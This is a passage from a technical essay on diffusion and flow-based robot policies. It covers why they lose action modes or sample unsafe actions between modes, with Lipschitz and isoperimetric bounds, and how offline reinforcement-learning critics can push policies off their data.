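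Zhang and colleagues trace the loss of modes to the random pairing of actions and noise. Suppose a batch in the obstacle example contains a left swerve (−1) paired with noise of 0.6 and a right swerve (+1) paired with noise of −0.4. When ᾱ is 0.25, the noisy actions are 0.02 and 0.15, so the network receives almost identical inputs with opposite targets. An ideal network would still separate the two swerves at lower noise levels, but a trained network may learn that separation too weakly, and then a small chance difference in training can push nearly every sample to the same side. In the Push-T policies, at the noise level where the modes start to separate, the prediction responded to movement from one mode towards the other only 5.6% as strongly as the ideal denoiser's did.

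The remedy changes only the pairing. For a batch of B action chunks, the program draws B noise vectors as usual and then finds the permutation ρ that minimises the total distance,

$$\rho^*=\arg\min_{\rho}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|\tilde a_i-\epsilon_{\rho(i)}\big\|,$$

where ãᵢ is chunk i, rescaled so that each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the batch. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems, solves this exactly. In the example, the original pairing has a total distance of 1.6 + 1.4 = 3.0. Swapping the two noise values reduces it to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and moves the noisy actions to −0.85 and 1.02, where the network can easily tell them apart. Nobody has to label the modes, and the sampler stays the same.

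The less-used direction rose to 35.00% of Push-T rollouts. In the table, "success" for Push-T is the share of the target that the block covers.

| Task | Less-used mode, standard | Less-used mode, matched noise | Success, standard | Success, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.40% | 35.00% | 95.16% | 95.39% |
| Stack Blocks | 3.33% | 20.00% | 96.67% | 96.67% |
| Place Bread | 4.44% | 33.33% | 100% | 97.78% |
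| Fruit-to-Plate (real robot) | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can-to-Bin (real robot) | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The real-robot tasks used a humanoid that could reach with either arm. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy of each kind per task and ran it at most 20 times, so the drops in success, of three rollouts and two, could be chance. The simulations, however, suggest that matched noise does lower success. In Rotate QR Code, a task with four modes, the standard policy never used one of them. With matched noise, the policy used that mode but succeeded in only 40% of those attempts, and overall success fell from 86.67% to 73.33%.

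Matching preserves the noise distribution over the whole batch, but not necessarily within each state. If every driver goes left in some state, matching tends to pair that state with noise from the left-hand side. At run time the sampler draws from the full normal distribution, so it can start from noise that the network rarely saw in that state during training. Zhang and colleagues classify each rollout by the mode it attempts, which doesn't measure whether actions in such cases stay close to the data.

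### Policies that replay their demonstrations

A policy is close to replaying its data when most noise samples lead to only two or three recorded action chunks. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that, when the dataset is small, diffusion policies generally work by finding the training image most similar to the current one and replaying the actions recorded with it.

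They trained a policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 positions. To detect playback, they compared each action sequence τ that the policy produced with the nearest recorded sequence τ₁ and the second nearest τ₂, using the average distance d between matching points:

$$S=1-\frac{d(\tau,\tau_1)}{d(\tau_1,\tau_2)}.$$

The score is 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a sequence halfway between the two recordings. When the cup was placed between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations rather than making the intermediate movement expected of a policy that generalises. It did much the same when the researchers moved the cup through an area they had left out of the training data, slid it out of the camera's view or put other objects on the table.

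The most extreme test replaced the fixed camera's image with a photograph of a cat or a dog. The policy still produced an action sequence very close to a recorded one, rather than erratic movements. Part of the input was presumably familiar, because the robot also had a camera on its wrist and the cup stood at a training position. With unfamiliar images, the policy tended to fall back on one or two recorded sequences, whether or not they suited the scene.

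He and colleagues then built an explicit lookup table, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). Its encoder gives similar codes to altered versions of the same training frame. At run time, ALT encodes the current camera images, finds the stored code with the highest cosine similarity and plays back the actions stored with it. Both ALT and the diffusion policy succeeded in all 30 training positions. ALT took about 0.009 seconds per decision, and the diffusion policy took about 2.65 seconds.

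ALT also flags an input as unfamiliar if its highest similarity is below a threshold, and the robot then switches to a safe fallback. The right threshold is hard to choose. Across seven altered scenes, ALT using only the images flagged all seven at a threshold of 0.9, including scenes where the retrieved actions were correct. At 0.75, it flagged two and retrieved the correct actions in the other five. The diffusion policy, which has no such flag, chose the wrong sequence in two of the seven. The flag is based on how familiar the scene looks, so it can't detect an unsuitable action in a scene that looks normal.

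A cloned policy that only replays recorded actions should seldom produce an action unlike any in the dataset, such as steering straight at an obstacle when every recorded driver swerved. But it can replay a common action in the wrong state, such as swerving left when the obstacle is on the left. A policy trained by pure imitation on a small dataset can therefore leave the data's support by retrieving an action that doesn't fit the current state, even if it copies every action exactly.

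This account stops applying in at least two situations, precise tasks and dense data. When Pan and colleagues tried a nearest-neighbour policy on Tool-Hang, which requires precision, it succeeded at best 12% of the time, far below both flow and regression. When He and colleagues trained diffusion models on points along simple curves, a large network reproduced the individual points if it had 20 of them, but recovered the whole curve from 100,000. Even with few points overall, it filled in short gaps between close neighbours. A policy needs to fill in gaps to handle a new cup position, but the same process can also produce actions between two modes.

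### Several modes only where there is a choice

Most moments in a task may not need more than one mode. A car on an empty road has nothing to decide, and noise in the sampler only gives the network more to learn. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, build a flow policy on this observation. Its sampler starts from a mixture of noise and the robot's own recent actions:

$$x(0)=(1-w)\odot a_{\text{past}}+w\odot\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

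A small network outputs a value of w between 0 and 1 for each action dimension, and ⊙ multiplies dimension by dimension. The policy is almost deterministic when w is near 0 and an ordinary flow when w is near 1. The number of sampling steps rises with the largest entry of w, so sampling is faster on easy parts of the task.

Without an extra loss, training would push w towards 0, because past actions are usually closer to the next action than noise is. For each training example, this loss is computed by finding the 20 others with the most similar past actions and measuring how much their next actions differ. It adds a penalty if the starting points are less spread out than those next actions. Because similarity is based on past actions and not on the scene, driving straight on an empty road and driving straight towards an obstacle can count as similar. The policy may then use more noise than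 it needs on the empty road, which makes it somewhat less efficient, but too little noise at the obstacle would be worse. In a 2D navigation task, a policy that started only from past actions sometimes settled on one route, but it often got stuck near an obstacle.

On four real-robot tasks, MARS balanced its modes at least about as well as ordinary flow matching and took about 5 milliseconds per decision instead of 28. These results fit the view that a policy needs no randomness for much of a task, but they don't show that this holds at a junction.

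### How much data do the modes need?

Standard policies do not always collapse, as the same navigation task shows most clearly. In 100 rollouts, plain flow matching trained on 200 demonstrations took four routes 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. When Jia and colleagues added a loss that compared each sampled action with the recorded one, the counts became 10, 36, 40 and 4. On a real cup-grasping task, plain flow matching came to favour one of two grasps when it had 50 demonstrations instead of 200, or when training ran for 800 epochs (passes through the data). Those tests used only ten rollouts per policy.

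Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, varied the data more systematically. Ordinary demonstrations record one action for each exact observation. The experiment instead recorded k actions for each one and kept the total at 1,000 examples. Write P̂ₖ for the k recorded actions in a state, and measure error by the Wasserstein distance W₁, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Then

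$$W_1(\pi,\beta)\;\le\;W_1(\pi,\hat P_k)+W_1(\hat P_k,\beta).$$

The first term on the right is small if the policy memorises its data, and the second depends only on k. In the obstacle example, the second term averages a little over 1 with one recorded action, because half the probability has to move from one cluster to the other. With a hundred recorded actions, it averages roughly 0.1. A policy that memorises its data can't reproduce a choice that was never recorded in that state.

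The synthetic task had four equally likely modes. A policy trained on one action per observation learned only one mode, and drawing more samples didn't reveal the others. A policy trained on a hundred actions per observation covered all four evenly. But with 100,000 training examples, the policy trained on one action per observation matched the others, because it had learned from similar observations instead of copying individual actions. In a simulated truck-unloading task, Chew Chia and colleagues asked the demonstrator for several actions from the same state. In one such state, ten samples from the resulting policy reached three of the four possible grasps, while ten from a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations all approached the same one.

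In small problems, reinforcement learning can generate plenty of data through trial and error. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a toy task with symmetric goals, a diffusion policy kept several directions as possible actions, while a Gaussian policy averaged them and barely moved.

| Setting | Training data | Modes of the standard generative policy |
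|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, four modes | 1,000 examples, one action per observation | One |
| Synthetic, four modes | 1,000 examples, 100 actions per observation | All four |
| Synthetic, four modes | 100,000 examples, one action per observation | All four |
| 2D navigation, four routes | 200 demonstrations | All four |
| Push-T, two directions | 206 demonstrations, mirrored | One in eight of ten runs |
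| Two-armed simulation, four modes | 206 demonstrations, mirrored | Three of four |
| Humanoid, either arm | 80 demonstrations, balanced | One |

Standard policies can keep every mode in simple tasks with enough data, but they often lose some in robot manipulation tasks with tens or hundreds of demonstrations. The amount of data only partly explains this. A hundred actions per observation were enough in the synthetic task, but the Push-T policies still collapsed in the state Zhang and colleagues tested, even though the data contained well over a hundred action chunks for it. The experiments differ in their networks, the length of their action chunks and how similar the modes are, and it isn't clear which of these matters most.

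The number of modes a policy learns also doesn't predict how often it samples actions outside the data. In the synthetic task with 1,000 examples, Chew Chia and colleagues found that a similar share of samples fell outside all four modes whether the policy had learned one mode or all four.

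## Why does sampling produce actions between the modes?

A policy that keeps two modes of its data has to map a single cloud of source noise onto separate clusters of good actions. A continuous map can stretch and squeeze the cloud but can't tear it, so some of the noise ends up in the gap between the clusters. The actions sampled there form a bridge between the modes, and their total probability is called the bridge mass. In the obstacle example, the gap is the collision zone, so the bridge mass is the collision rate.

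### Crossing the gap

Suppose a policy turns the noise value −1 into a left swerve and +1 into a right swerve. The action changes continuously with the noise, so some noise value between −1 and +1 gives the action 0, which steers straight at the obstacle. Nearby noise values give actions near 0. These values fill an interval, and the normal distribution gives every interval a positive probability, so the policy has a positive probability of sampling these actions.

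Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove the same result for noise and actions of any dimension. They study robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction, and call an action a hallucination if it breaks a physical constraint, for example by pushing a gripper through a solid object. The proof assumes that the source noise has positive density throughout a connected region, that the action changes continuously with the noise, and that the safe actions form at least two pieces separated by forbidden actions. It doesn't assume that the map from noise to action is invertible, so it covers one-step actors as well as ideal flows.

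A positive probability can still be tiny, as it is for the recorded drivers. How tiny it can be depends on how steeply the map can rise. For a fixed state, write f(z) for the action that noise z produces. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which

$$|f(z)-f(z')|\;\le\;L\,|z-z'|\qquad\text{for all }z,z'.$$

To get from one side of the collision zone to the other, f has to rise from −0.5 to 0.5, so the noise interval that leads into the zone is at least 1/L wide. If the policy swerves left and right equally often, the cheapest place for that interval is around zero, and

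$$\text{bridge mass}\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2L}\right)-1\;\approx\;\frac{0.4}{L}.$$

| L | Width of the noise interval | Lowest possible collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.40% |
| 1.4 million | 0.0000007 | about 3 in 10 million |

The first row is effectively the single Gaussian clone, and the last row shows what a policy needs to collide as rarely as the drivers it imitates.

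The minimum bridge mass is smaller when the split is uneven, because the crossing can then lie in the tail of the noise distribution. At L = 10, the minimum is about 1.8% for a policy that goes right 90% of the time and about 0.27% for one that goes right 99% of the time. A policy that never goes left needs no bridge.

### Noise with many dimensions

A chunk of actions for a robot arm may need 56 dimensions of noise, but the extra dimensions do not lower the minimum probability of the crossing between modes. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set of noise vectors has probability p, then adding every point within a distance r of it gives a set with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r), whatever the dimension. The minimum is reached when the original set is everything on one side of a flat cut through the noise.

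Now let the set be all the noise that leads to the left-hand cluster. If the gap has width D, any noise that leads to the right-hand cluster is at least D/L away from this set. Everything closer than that, but outside the set, must lead into the gap:

$$\text{bridge mass}\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{D}{L}\right)-p .$$

With p = 0.48, D = 1 and L = 10, this gives 4% again.

From the same inequality, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) derive, in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, how steep a map must be to reproduce two equal Gaussian clusters exactly. With centres μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviation σ,

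$$L\;\ge\;\sigma\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{8\sigma^2}\right).$$

In the obstacle example this is 0.1 × e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰, which is the slope of the exact flow at z = 0. But a policy with an L of only 1.4 million can match the drivers' collision rate, even if its density at the centre of the obstacle is wrong.

Salmona and colleagues warn that the distance between modes tends to grow with dimension, even though dimension does not appear in the inequality. Suppose a chunk holds eight steering values, and a safe chunk keeps all eight below −0.5 or all eight above 0.5. The two safe sets are then √8, or about 2.8, apart, compared with 1 for a single steering value. At L = 10, a policy split evenly between them now has a bridge mass of at least 11%.

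### Invalid actions or missing modes

Soh and Lim extend the bound to any number of modes M. They assume that the modes are at least 2W apart and that a forbidden margin of width W surrounds each one. The map needs to have Lipschitz constant L only for noise vectors no longer than some radius R. If pᵢ is the probability of drawing such a vector and landing in mode i, and q(R) is the probability of drawing a longer one, the probability H of a forbidden action satisfies

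$$H\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)+\frac WL\right)-p_i\right]-q(R).$$

The sum is the total noise in the thin shells around each mode's region. In the obstacle example, W is 0.5, and at L = 10 each of the two shells holds about 2% of the noise, which gives a minimum of 4%. With the same W and L and equally likely modes, the minimum rises to 6% for four modes and 9% for sixteen.

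The last term can make the bound useless if R is too small. Noise vectors in 56 dimensions typically have length about 7.5, so if R = 3, nearly all of them fall outside the ball and the right-hand side is negative. R has to be around 10 before the correction becomes negligible, and L then has to hold over that larger ball.

To test the bound, Soh and Lim trained flow and diffusion models on two-dimensional actions drawn from parallel safe strips with forbidden gaps between them. They drew a million samples for each setting and estimated L from small changes to the noise. The share of forbidden actions could rise roughly in line with the number of modes covered, and it grew with the ratio of W to the estimated L. Some of these actions may not have been on a bridge, because the strips had hard edges and a sample that narrowly missed its strip or overshot the outermost one also counted as forbidden.

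Soh and Lim conclude that a policy must either accept some invalid actions or give up modes, and that more data and better optimisation don't remove this choice. They are right that a policy that keeps its modes can't reduce the probability of invalid actions to zero, but the minimum probability depends on L, which training can change. If training makes the map ten times steeper, the minimum bridge mass falls to about a tenth.

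Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, put the same trade-off into one line. Let N be the number of modes to which the policy gives probability above a threshold τ, Δ the smallest distance between modes, B the bridge mass and φ the standard normal density. Then

$$L\,B\;\ge\;(N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

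A policy therefore needs L/Δ to be at least about 1.3 × (N − 1) to keep each of N modes above 1% of the mass and the bridge mass at or below 1%.

Datres and colleagues used four simulated navigation tasks with known modes. The policy received one image at the start and output a whole trajectory of 60 two-dimensional actions. For a flow policy, they measured how far the output moved as the noise passed from one mode's region to another's, and what fraction of the noise in between gave invalid trajectories. The fourth column below follows from the inequality.

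| Task | Modes | Measured L/Δ | L/Δ needed for a 1% bridge | Invalid fraction between modes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | 1.3 | negligible | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | 4 | negligible | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 20 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 (15 kept) | 1.67 | 19 | 55% | 41% |

The two policies that were steep enough almost always succeeded, while the other two failed more than half the time. We would expect this from the inequality, but with only four tasks we can't separate the effect of steepness from the effect of having sixteen modes. Measuring L with small changes in the noise can also miss the steepest part of the map, so the true L may be higher. The fraction in the fifth column comes from noise chosen between modes, so it may differ from the bridge mass under ordinary sampling.

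Datres and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of modes for a given L, but it is much too loose to explain any of these failures. The limit allows sixteen modes above 1% each at an L/Δ of only about 0.03, and even the Corridor policy's L/Δ was fifty times that.

Losing a mode can be better than producing actions between modes. On a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, a regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. Another policy lost one of the grasps during training and still succeeded 85% of the time. States with more than one mode may also be less common than benchmark descriptions suggest. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes in five sets of simulated robot demonstrations and found averages between 1.0 and 1.2 per state, so high scores on those tasks are little evidence of whether a policy produces actions between modes.

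Whether a bridge action does harm depends partly on how long it lasts. Soh and Lim note that if each action is a small movement, the safe actions in a state often form one connected set. A car that steers at 0 for a tenth of a second far from the obstacle can still swerve. If it commits to a chunk lasting several seconds, the safe chunks form two separate sets, one for each route around the obstacle.

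Smooth maps have a second difficulty, even with only one mode. To grasp a mug from the side, a robot must put its hand at the right distance, facing the right way. Soh and Lim model the valid grasps as a thin tube around a two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space. Halving the tolerance shrinks the tube's volume by a factor of about 2⁵, or 32, so a policy needs about 32 times the density there to hit the tube as often. An invertible sampler can do this only by squeezing noise together near the tube, so a good one must be extremely flat within modes as well as extremely steep between them.

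### Do many steps escape the limit?

Salmona and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict all this. They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model on 50,000 points from two equal Gaussian clusters, centred on −m and +m with standard deviation 1. With m = 10, this is the obstacle example with every number multiplied by ten. The VAE and GAN each turn noise into a sample in a single pass through a network. The VAE put many samples between the clusters, and the GAN avoided the gap but missed parts of the clusters. The diffusion model had neither problem, although its network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. Salmona and colleagues concluded that diffusion models don't have this limitation.

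The bound still holds, because L describes the whole map from noise to sample, and a diffusion sampler applies its network many times to compute that map. Salmona and colleagues suggest this as the probable explanation. If no step stretches distances by more than a factor of 2, a one-step sampler has an L of at most 2 and must collide at least 20% of the time in the obstacle example. Ten such steps can reach an L of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which lowers the minimum collision rate to 0.04%.

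More steps also let a sampler follow its velocity field more closely. The exact velocity in the obstacle example has a formula, so the collision rate of Euler's method can be worked out for any number of steps, with no learning error at all:

| Euler steps | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.064% |
| Exact solution | 0.00003% |

Even with ten steps, the sampler collides more than 2,000 times as often as the recorded drivers. A car that met a thousand such obstacles would have a 47% chance of hitting at least one. A histogram of generated samples can easily miss events this rare, so the empty gap in the diffusion model's histogram is weak evidence about rare actions.

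The bound also holds when the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. Soh and Lim treat all the random draws as one long noise vector, and the isoperimetric inequality holds in any dimension. The bound then depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the map from that vector to the action.

One-step actors seem more likely than multi-step samplers to produce actions between the modes, because a single network has to supply all the steepness of the map from noise to action. Park and colleagues distil such an actor from a flow. In the obstacle example, the flow's end point jumps from about −0.76 to 0.76 as the noise goes from −0.01 to 0.01. A one-step actor limited to L = 10 could replace the jump with a ramp and copy the flow everywhere else. The ramp would add only about 0.013 to the mean squared error, against an action variance of 1.01, but it would raise the collision rate to about 4%. A low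 distillation loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the actor avoids the obstacle.

Many common ways of stabilising training make this worse because they limit L. Spectral normalisation, for example, prevents each layer of a network from stretching its input. When Salmona and colleagues applied it to the GAN's generator, L could not exceed 1, and the generator produced only one cluster. When they instead used a penalty that allowed L to reach 5, 15 or 25, the generator began to produce both clusters but became more likely to miss parts of them. These experiments used one-dimensional toy data, not robot actions, and a one-step actor trained by distillation has a separate target for each noise value, which a GAN lacks. The argument that one-step actors are more likely to produce actions between the modes therefore relies mainly on the geometry.

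### How training rounds off the jump

A multi-step sampler can be steep enough in principle, but its network has to learn a velocity field that changes abruptly. In the obstacle example, the slope of the exact velocity at the midpoint between the clusters is −1 at the start, about 2 at the halfway point, 70 at t = 0.8 and about 360 at t = 0.94. Nearly all the separation happens late, over a very short distance.

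The score has the same cliff. With almost no noise left, the exact score in the example is

$$\nabla_x\log\beta(x)\;=\;\frac{\tanh(100\,x)-x}{0.01},$$

which goes from nearly −100 just left of the midpoint to nearly +100 just right of it. Now replace the score at each point by its average over a window reaching 0.2 to either side, as a crude model of a network that can't follow the jump. At x = 0.02, the exact score is about +94 and the smoothed score about +8. Both push the sample to the right, but the smoothed one pushes less than a tenth as hard, and the sampler may finish before the action has left the collision zone.

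In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues found this kind of smoothing in trained networks. They drew 50,000 training points from three equally likely Gaussian clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3 with standard deviation 0.05. Neighbouring centres are 20 standard deviations apart, as in the obstacle example. They trained a standard diffusion model with 1,000 steps and drew 100 million samples from it, enough to see very rare events. Some samples fell between neighbouring clusters, where the training set had no points and the true distribution has almost no probability. These samples were rarer farther from the clusters.

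Aithal and colleagues found that the network had smoothed the true score's sharp jumps between clusters, mainly in the last 20 or so denoising steps. When they ran the same sampler with the true score, they saw no samples between the clusters. So in this experiment, those samples came from the smoothed score the network had learned, and the sampler and the geometry of the clusters were not enough to produce a visible number of them.

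Three things changed the amount of interpolation:

- More training data reduced it.
- More sampling steps reduced it. Aithal and colleagues describe the frequency as inversely proportional to the number of steps.
- Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 greatly reduced the number of samples between it and the second.

Fewer samples fall between distant clusters than between close ones. This is surprising because the isoperimetric bound predicts a larger bridge mass for a wider gap, although that prediction assumes a fixed L and each trained model has its own. One plausible reason is that distant clusters separate at higher noise levels, which leaves the sampler more steps to move samples out of the gap. Aithal and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-dimensional test with 25 clusters in a square grid, where the samples in the gaps lay between nearest neighbours. When they rotated the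 grid into a diamond, these samples still lay between nearest neighbours, and none appeared along the horizontal axis.

In a more complicated space, a sample between two modes need not look like their average. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of its samples contained the same shape twice. In the network's internal representation, images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. An action chunk could similarly start along the left-hand route and finish along the right-hand one.

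These errors can build up when a model learns from its own output. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on the 25-cluster grid, then repeatedly trained a new model on samples from the previous one. By the twentieth generation, the clusters had almost merged into one.

### Spotting a sample on the bridge

The steepness that makes the gap hard to learn also gives bridge samples away. At each denoising step, the network predicts the clean sample. For a sample that is heading into a cluster, this prediction settles down well before the end. For one caught near the midpoint, small movements keep changing the prediction from one cluster to the other. Aithal and colleagues measure this by the variance of the predictions over a window of n steps,

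$$\mathrm{Hal}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i}\Big(\hat x_0^{(i)}-\bar x_0\Big)^2,$$

where x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ is the prediction at step i and x̄₀ is the average prediction over the window. They reject samples whose variance is too high.

| Data | Bad samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

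In the last row, the bad samples were hands with missing or extra fingers, which the researchers labelled by eye in about 130 images.

Suppose 0.1% of a policy's sampled actions cause collisions and the detector performs as it did on the three clusters. Out of 100,000 samples, it would reject 95 of the 100 collisions and about 2,000 good actions. Most alarms would be false, but each requires only drawing another sample, and the collision rate among the accepted actions would fall to about 0.005%.

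The detector needs a trajectory, though. Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 of 1,000 steps on the three clusters. A policy that takes only five steps provides much less information, and a one-step actor has no trajectory. For one-step generators, Salmona and colleagues point to an earlier proposal to reject samples where the map from noise to output is very steep, on the grounds that a map is steepest where it jumps between modes. This would suit a one-step actor in the obstacle example, where the map is steep around z = 0 and nearly flat elsewhere. If the actor had smoothed the jump into a gradual slope, its actions between the modes would be harder to detect.

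### Giving the source a gap of its own

The bounds assume that the source noise is a standard normal, which is densest where an evenly split policy has to cross between modes. Reshaping the source moves probability away from that point. If half of the noise comes from a normal distribution centred on −3 and half from one centred on +3, each with standard deviation 1, the density at zero falls from 0.40 to 0.0044. For a map with L = 10 that crosses there, the minimum bridge mass falls from 4% to 0.04%. It remains positive because the two halves of the source overlap slightly.

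A policy can avoid producing actions between the modes by first picking left or right at random, then using a separate continuous map for each side. Neither map has to cross the gap, so both can be smooth. Soh and Lim recommend designs of this kind and cite two robot systems as suggestive support. One is a flow policy with several expert networks, and the other samples discrete plan symbols along with a continuous trajectory. Both improved task performance, but this is only indirect evidence that they produce fewer actions between the modes.

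The number of modes also changes from state to state. A source with two clusters suits a road with an obstacle in the middle, but on an empty road both clusters should lead to the same action, and if a parked car blocks the left side, the left cluster has no safe action on that side. The policy therefore has to learn from the state how to shape its source or weight its discrete choice. Soh and Lim note that whatever makes the choice then has to get it right. If it picks left when the left is blocked, even a perfectly smooth action map will steer the car into the parked one.

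## How does a learned critic pull a policy out of its data?

A cloned policy produces actions between the modes as a side effect of fitting the data with a smooth map. Reinforcement learning then makes actions with high critic estimates more likely, and some of those estimates are wrong. If the critic overrates steering at the obstacle, training makes collisions more likely, and this happens more easily if the clone already produces a few.

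### The density an ideal update aims for

Many offline methods weigh the critic's estimate against a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. If the penalty is the reverse KL with weight α (unrelated to the noise factors αᵢ), the objective in one state is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta).$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\beta(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\int\beta(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\,da .$$

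Solving the first equation for Q and substituting the result into J gives

$$J(\pi)=\alpha\log Z(s)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*. Nahim and colleagues point out that this solution assumes the true Q and is only an idealised target when a learned critic replaces Q.

The target density is zero wherever β is zero, so an ideal update never leaves the support of β. It can, however, multiply a low density by an enormous factor. Suppose the critic gives every swerve the same value and gives every action in the collision zone a value higher by h. If the policy collided with probability p before the update, it now collides with probability

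$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{h/\alpha}}{1-p+p\,e^{h/\alpha}} .$$

| Starting policy | Collisions before | h that raises collisions to 1% | h that raises collisions to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded drivers | 3 in 10 million | 10.5α | 15α |
| Exact velocity, ten Euler steps | 0.064% | 2.8α | 7.4α |
| Clone with a 0.4% bridge | 0.4% | 0.9α | 5.5α |
| Clone with a 4% bridge | 4% | already higher | 3.2α |
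| Single Gaussian | 38% | already higher | 0.5α |

If returns are around 100 and α is 1, half of the drivers' policy's actions become collisions once the critic scores a collision about 15 higher than a swerve. For a clone with a 0.4% bridge, an excess of 5.5 is enough. The critic's error must be larger than this excess, h, because it also has to cancel the true difference in value between a swerve and a collision.

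A critic can also shrink the bridge. If it correctly rates right swerves 5α above left ones, only 0.7% of the swerves in the target go left. The minimum bridge mass then falls from 4% to about 0.2% for a map with a Lipschitz constant of 10.

### Sending the critic's gradient through the sampler

Diffusion-QL, from 2022, established the most direct way to combine a diffusion policy with a critic. Wang and colleagues add one term to the cloning loss:

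$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_d(\theta)-\frac{\eta}{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}|Q|}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

η sets the balance between the two terms, and dividing by the average size of the critic's estimates makes it less dependent on the scale of the rewards. For the second term, training runs the whole sampler to get an action, computes the gradient of Q at that action, and passes it back through every denoising step by the chain rule. It then updates the network so that the same noise would lead to an action with a higher Q-value.

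The actor can produce off-support actions because the cloning loss is computed on recorded actions, not sampled ones. The loss measures only how well the network removes noise from those recorded actions, so a sample in the gap does not directly increase it. It resembles the forward KL in this respect, so the margin of 15α, which comes from the reverse KL, does not apply.

They can also enter through the critic. Its target uses a next action drawn from a slowly updated copy of the policy and takes the lower of two critics' estimates for that action. Taking the lower estimate helps if only one critic overrates the action, but not if both do.

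Rare actions between the modes can have a disproportionate effect on the gradient. When the ideal flow in the obstacle example uses ten Euler steps, the later steps multiply the critic's slope by roughly 1,000 before it reaches the first step, for a sample that starts at z = 0. The factor is less than 0.2 for a typical sample that ends inside a cluster. This is one way backpropagation through a long sampler can become unstable.

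The frequency of such actions also matters. If 0.4% of a clone's samples fall in the bridge, a batch of 256 contains about one collision, and each collision can lead the actor to follow the critic's error. A policy that collided as rarely as the recorded drivers would produce about 70 collisions in a million batches.

Wang and colleagues tested Diffusion-QL on a problem with a single state and 10,000 two-dimensional actions in four tight clusters, each with a different average reward. Its policy moved to the cluster with the highest average reward. With two denoising steps, it still sampled a few actions near regions without data, while with 50 steps it stayed within the data. But they chose five steps for the D4RL benchmarks, where that was accurate enough and took much less computation.

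The quality of the clone affects what a critic does to it. In the same problem, a conditional variational autoencoder found all four clusters but put high density between them. On D4RL, Wang and colleagues compared this model with a diffusion policy, each with and without the critic's gradient. On a mixture of medium-level and expert data for a simulated walker, the critic lowered the autoencoder's score from 102.5 to 50.5 and raised the diffusion policy's from 103.1 to 111.2. This fits the idea that a critic does more harm to a clone that puts a lot of density between clusters. But the autoencoder's score with the critic varied widely between runs, and on the hopping robot the critic raised the autoencoder's score from 69.9 to 109.2.

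### Moving a one-step actor

Flow Q-Learning avoids the long chain of gradients. Park and colleagues clone the data with a multi-step flow, which the critic never changes, and train the one-step actor μ_ω on

$$\mathcal L(\omega)=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}(\omega)-\mathbb E_{\,s\sim\mathcal D,\;z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[Q\big(s,\mu_\omega(s,z)\big)\big],$$

where λ sets how strongly the actor has to copy the flow. Lv, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning*, note that the method reduces computation but needs careful tuning.

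The loss can be worked out separately for each noise value. Write a₀ for the flow's action. An actor flexible enough to choose any action a for that noise minimises λ‖a − a₀‖² − Q(s, a), so at a smooth minimum

$$a=a_0+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The actor therefore shifts its actions toward higher critic estimates, by an amount that depends on λ. The penalty grows with the distance moved and does not depend on how common the new action is in the data. Moving a swerve from 1 to 0.5, the edge of the collision zone, adds a penalty of λ/4. If the critic's estimate is λ/4 higher for collisions than for swerves, the best actor under this loss sends about half of its swerves into the obstacle, even though the drivers almost never collided.

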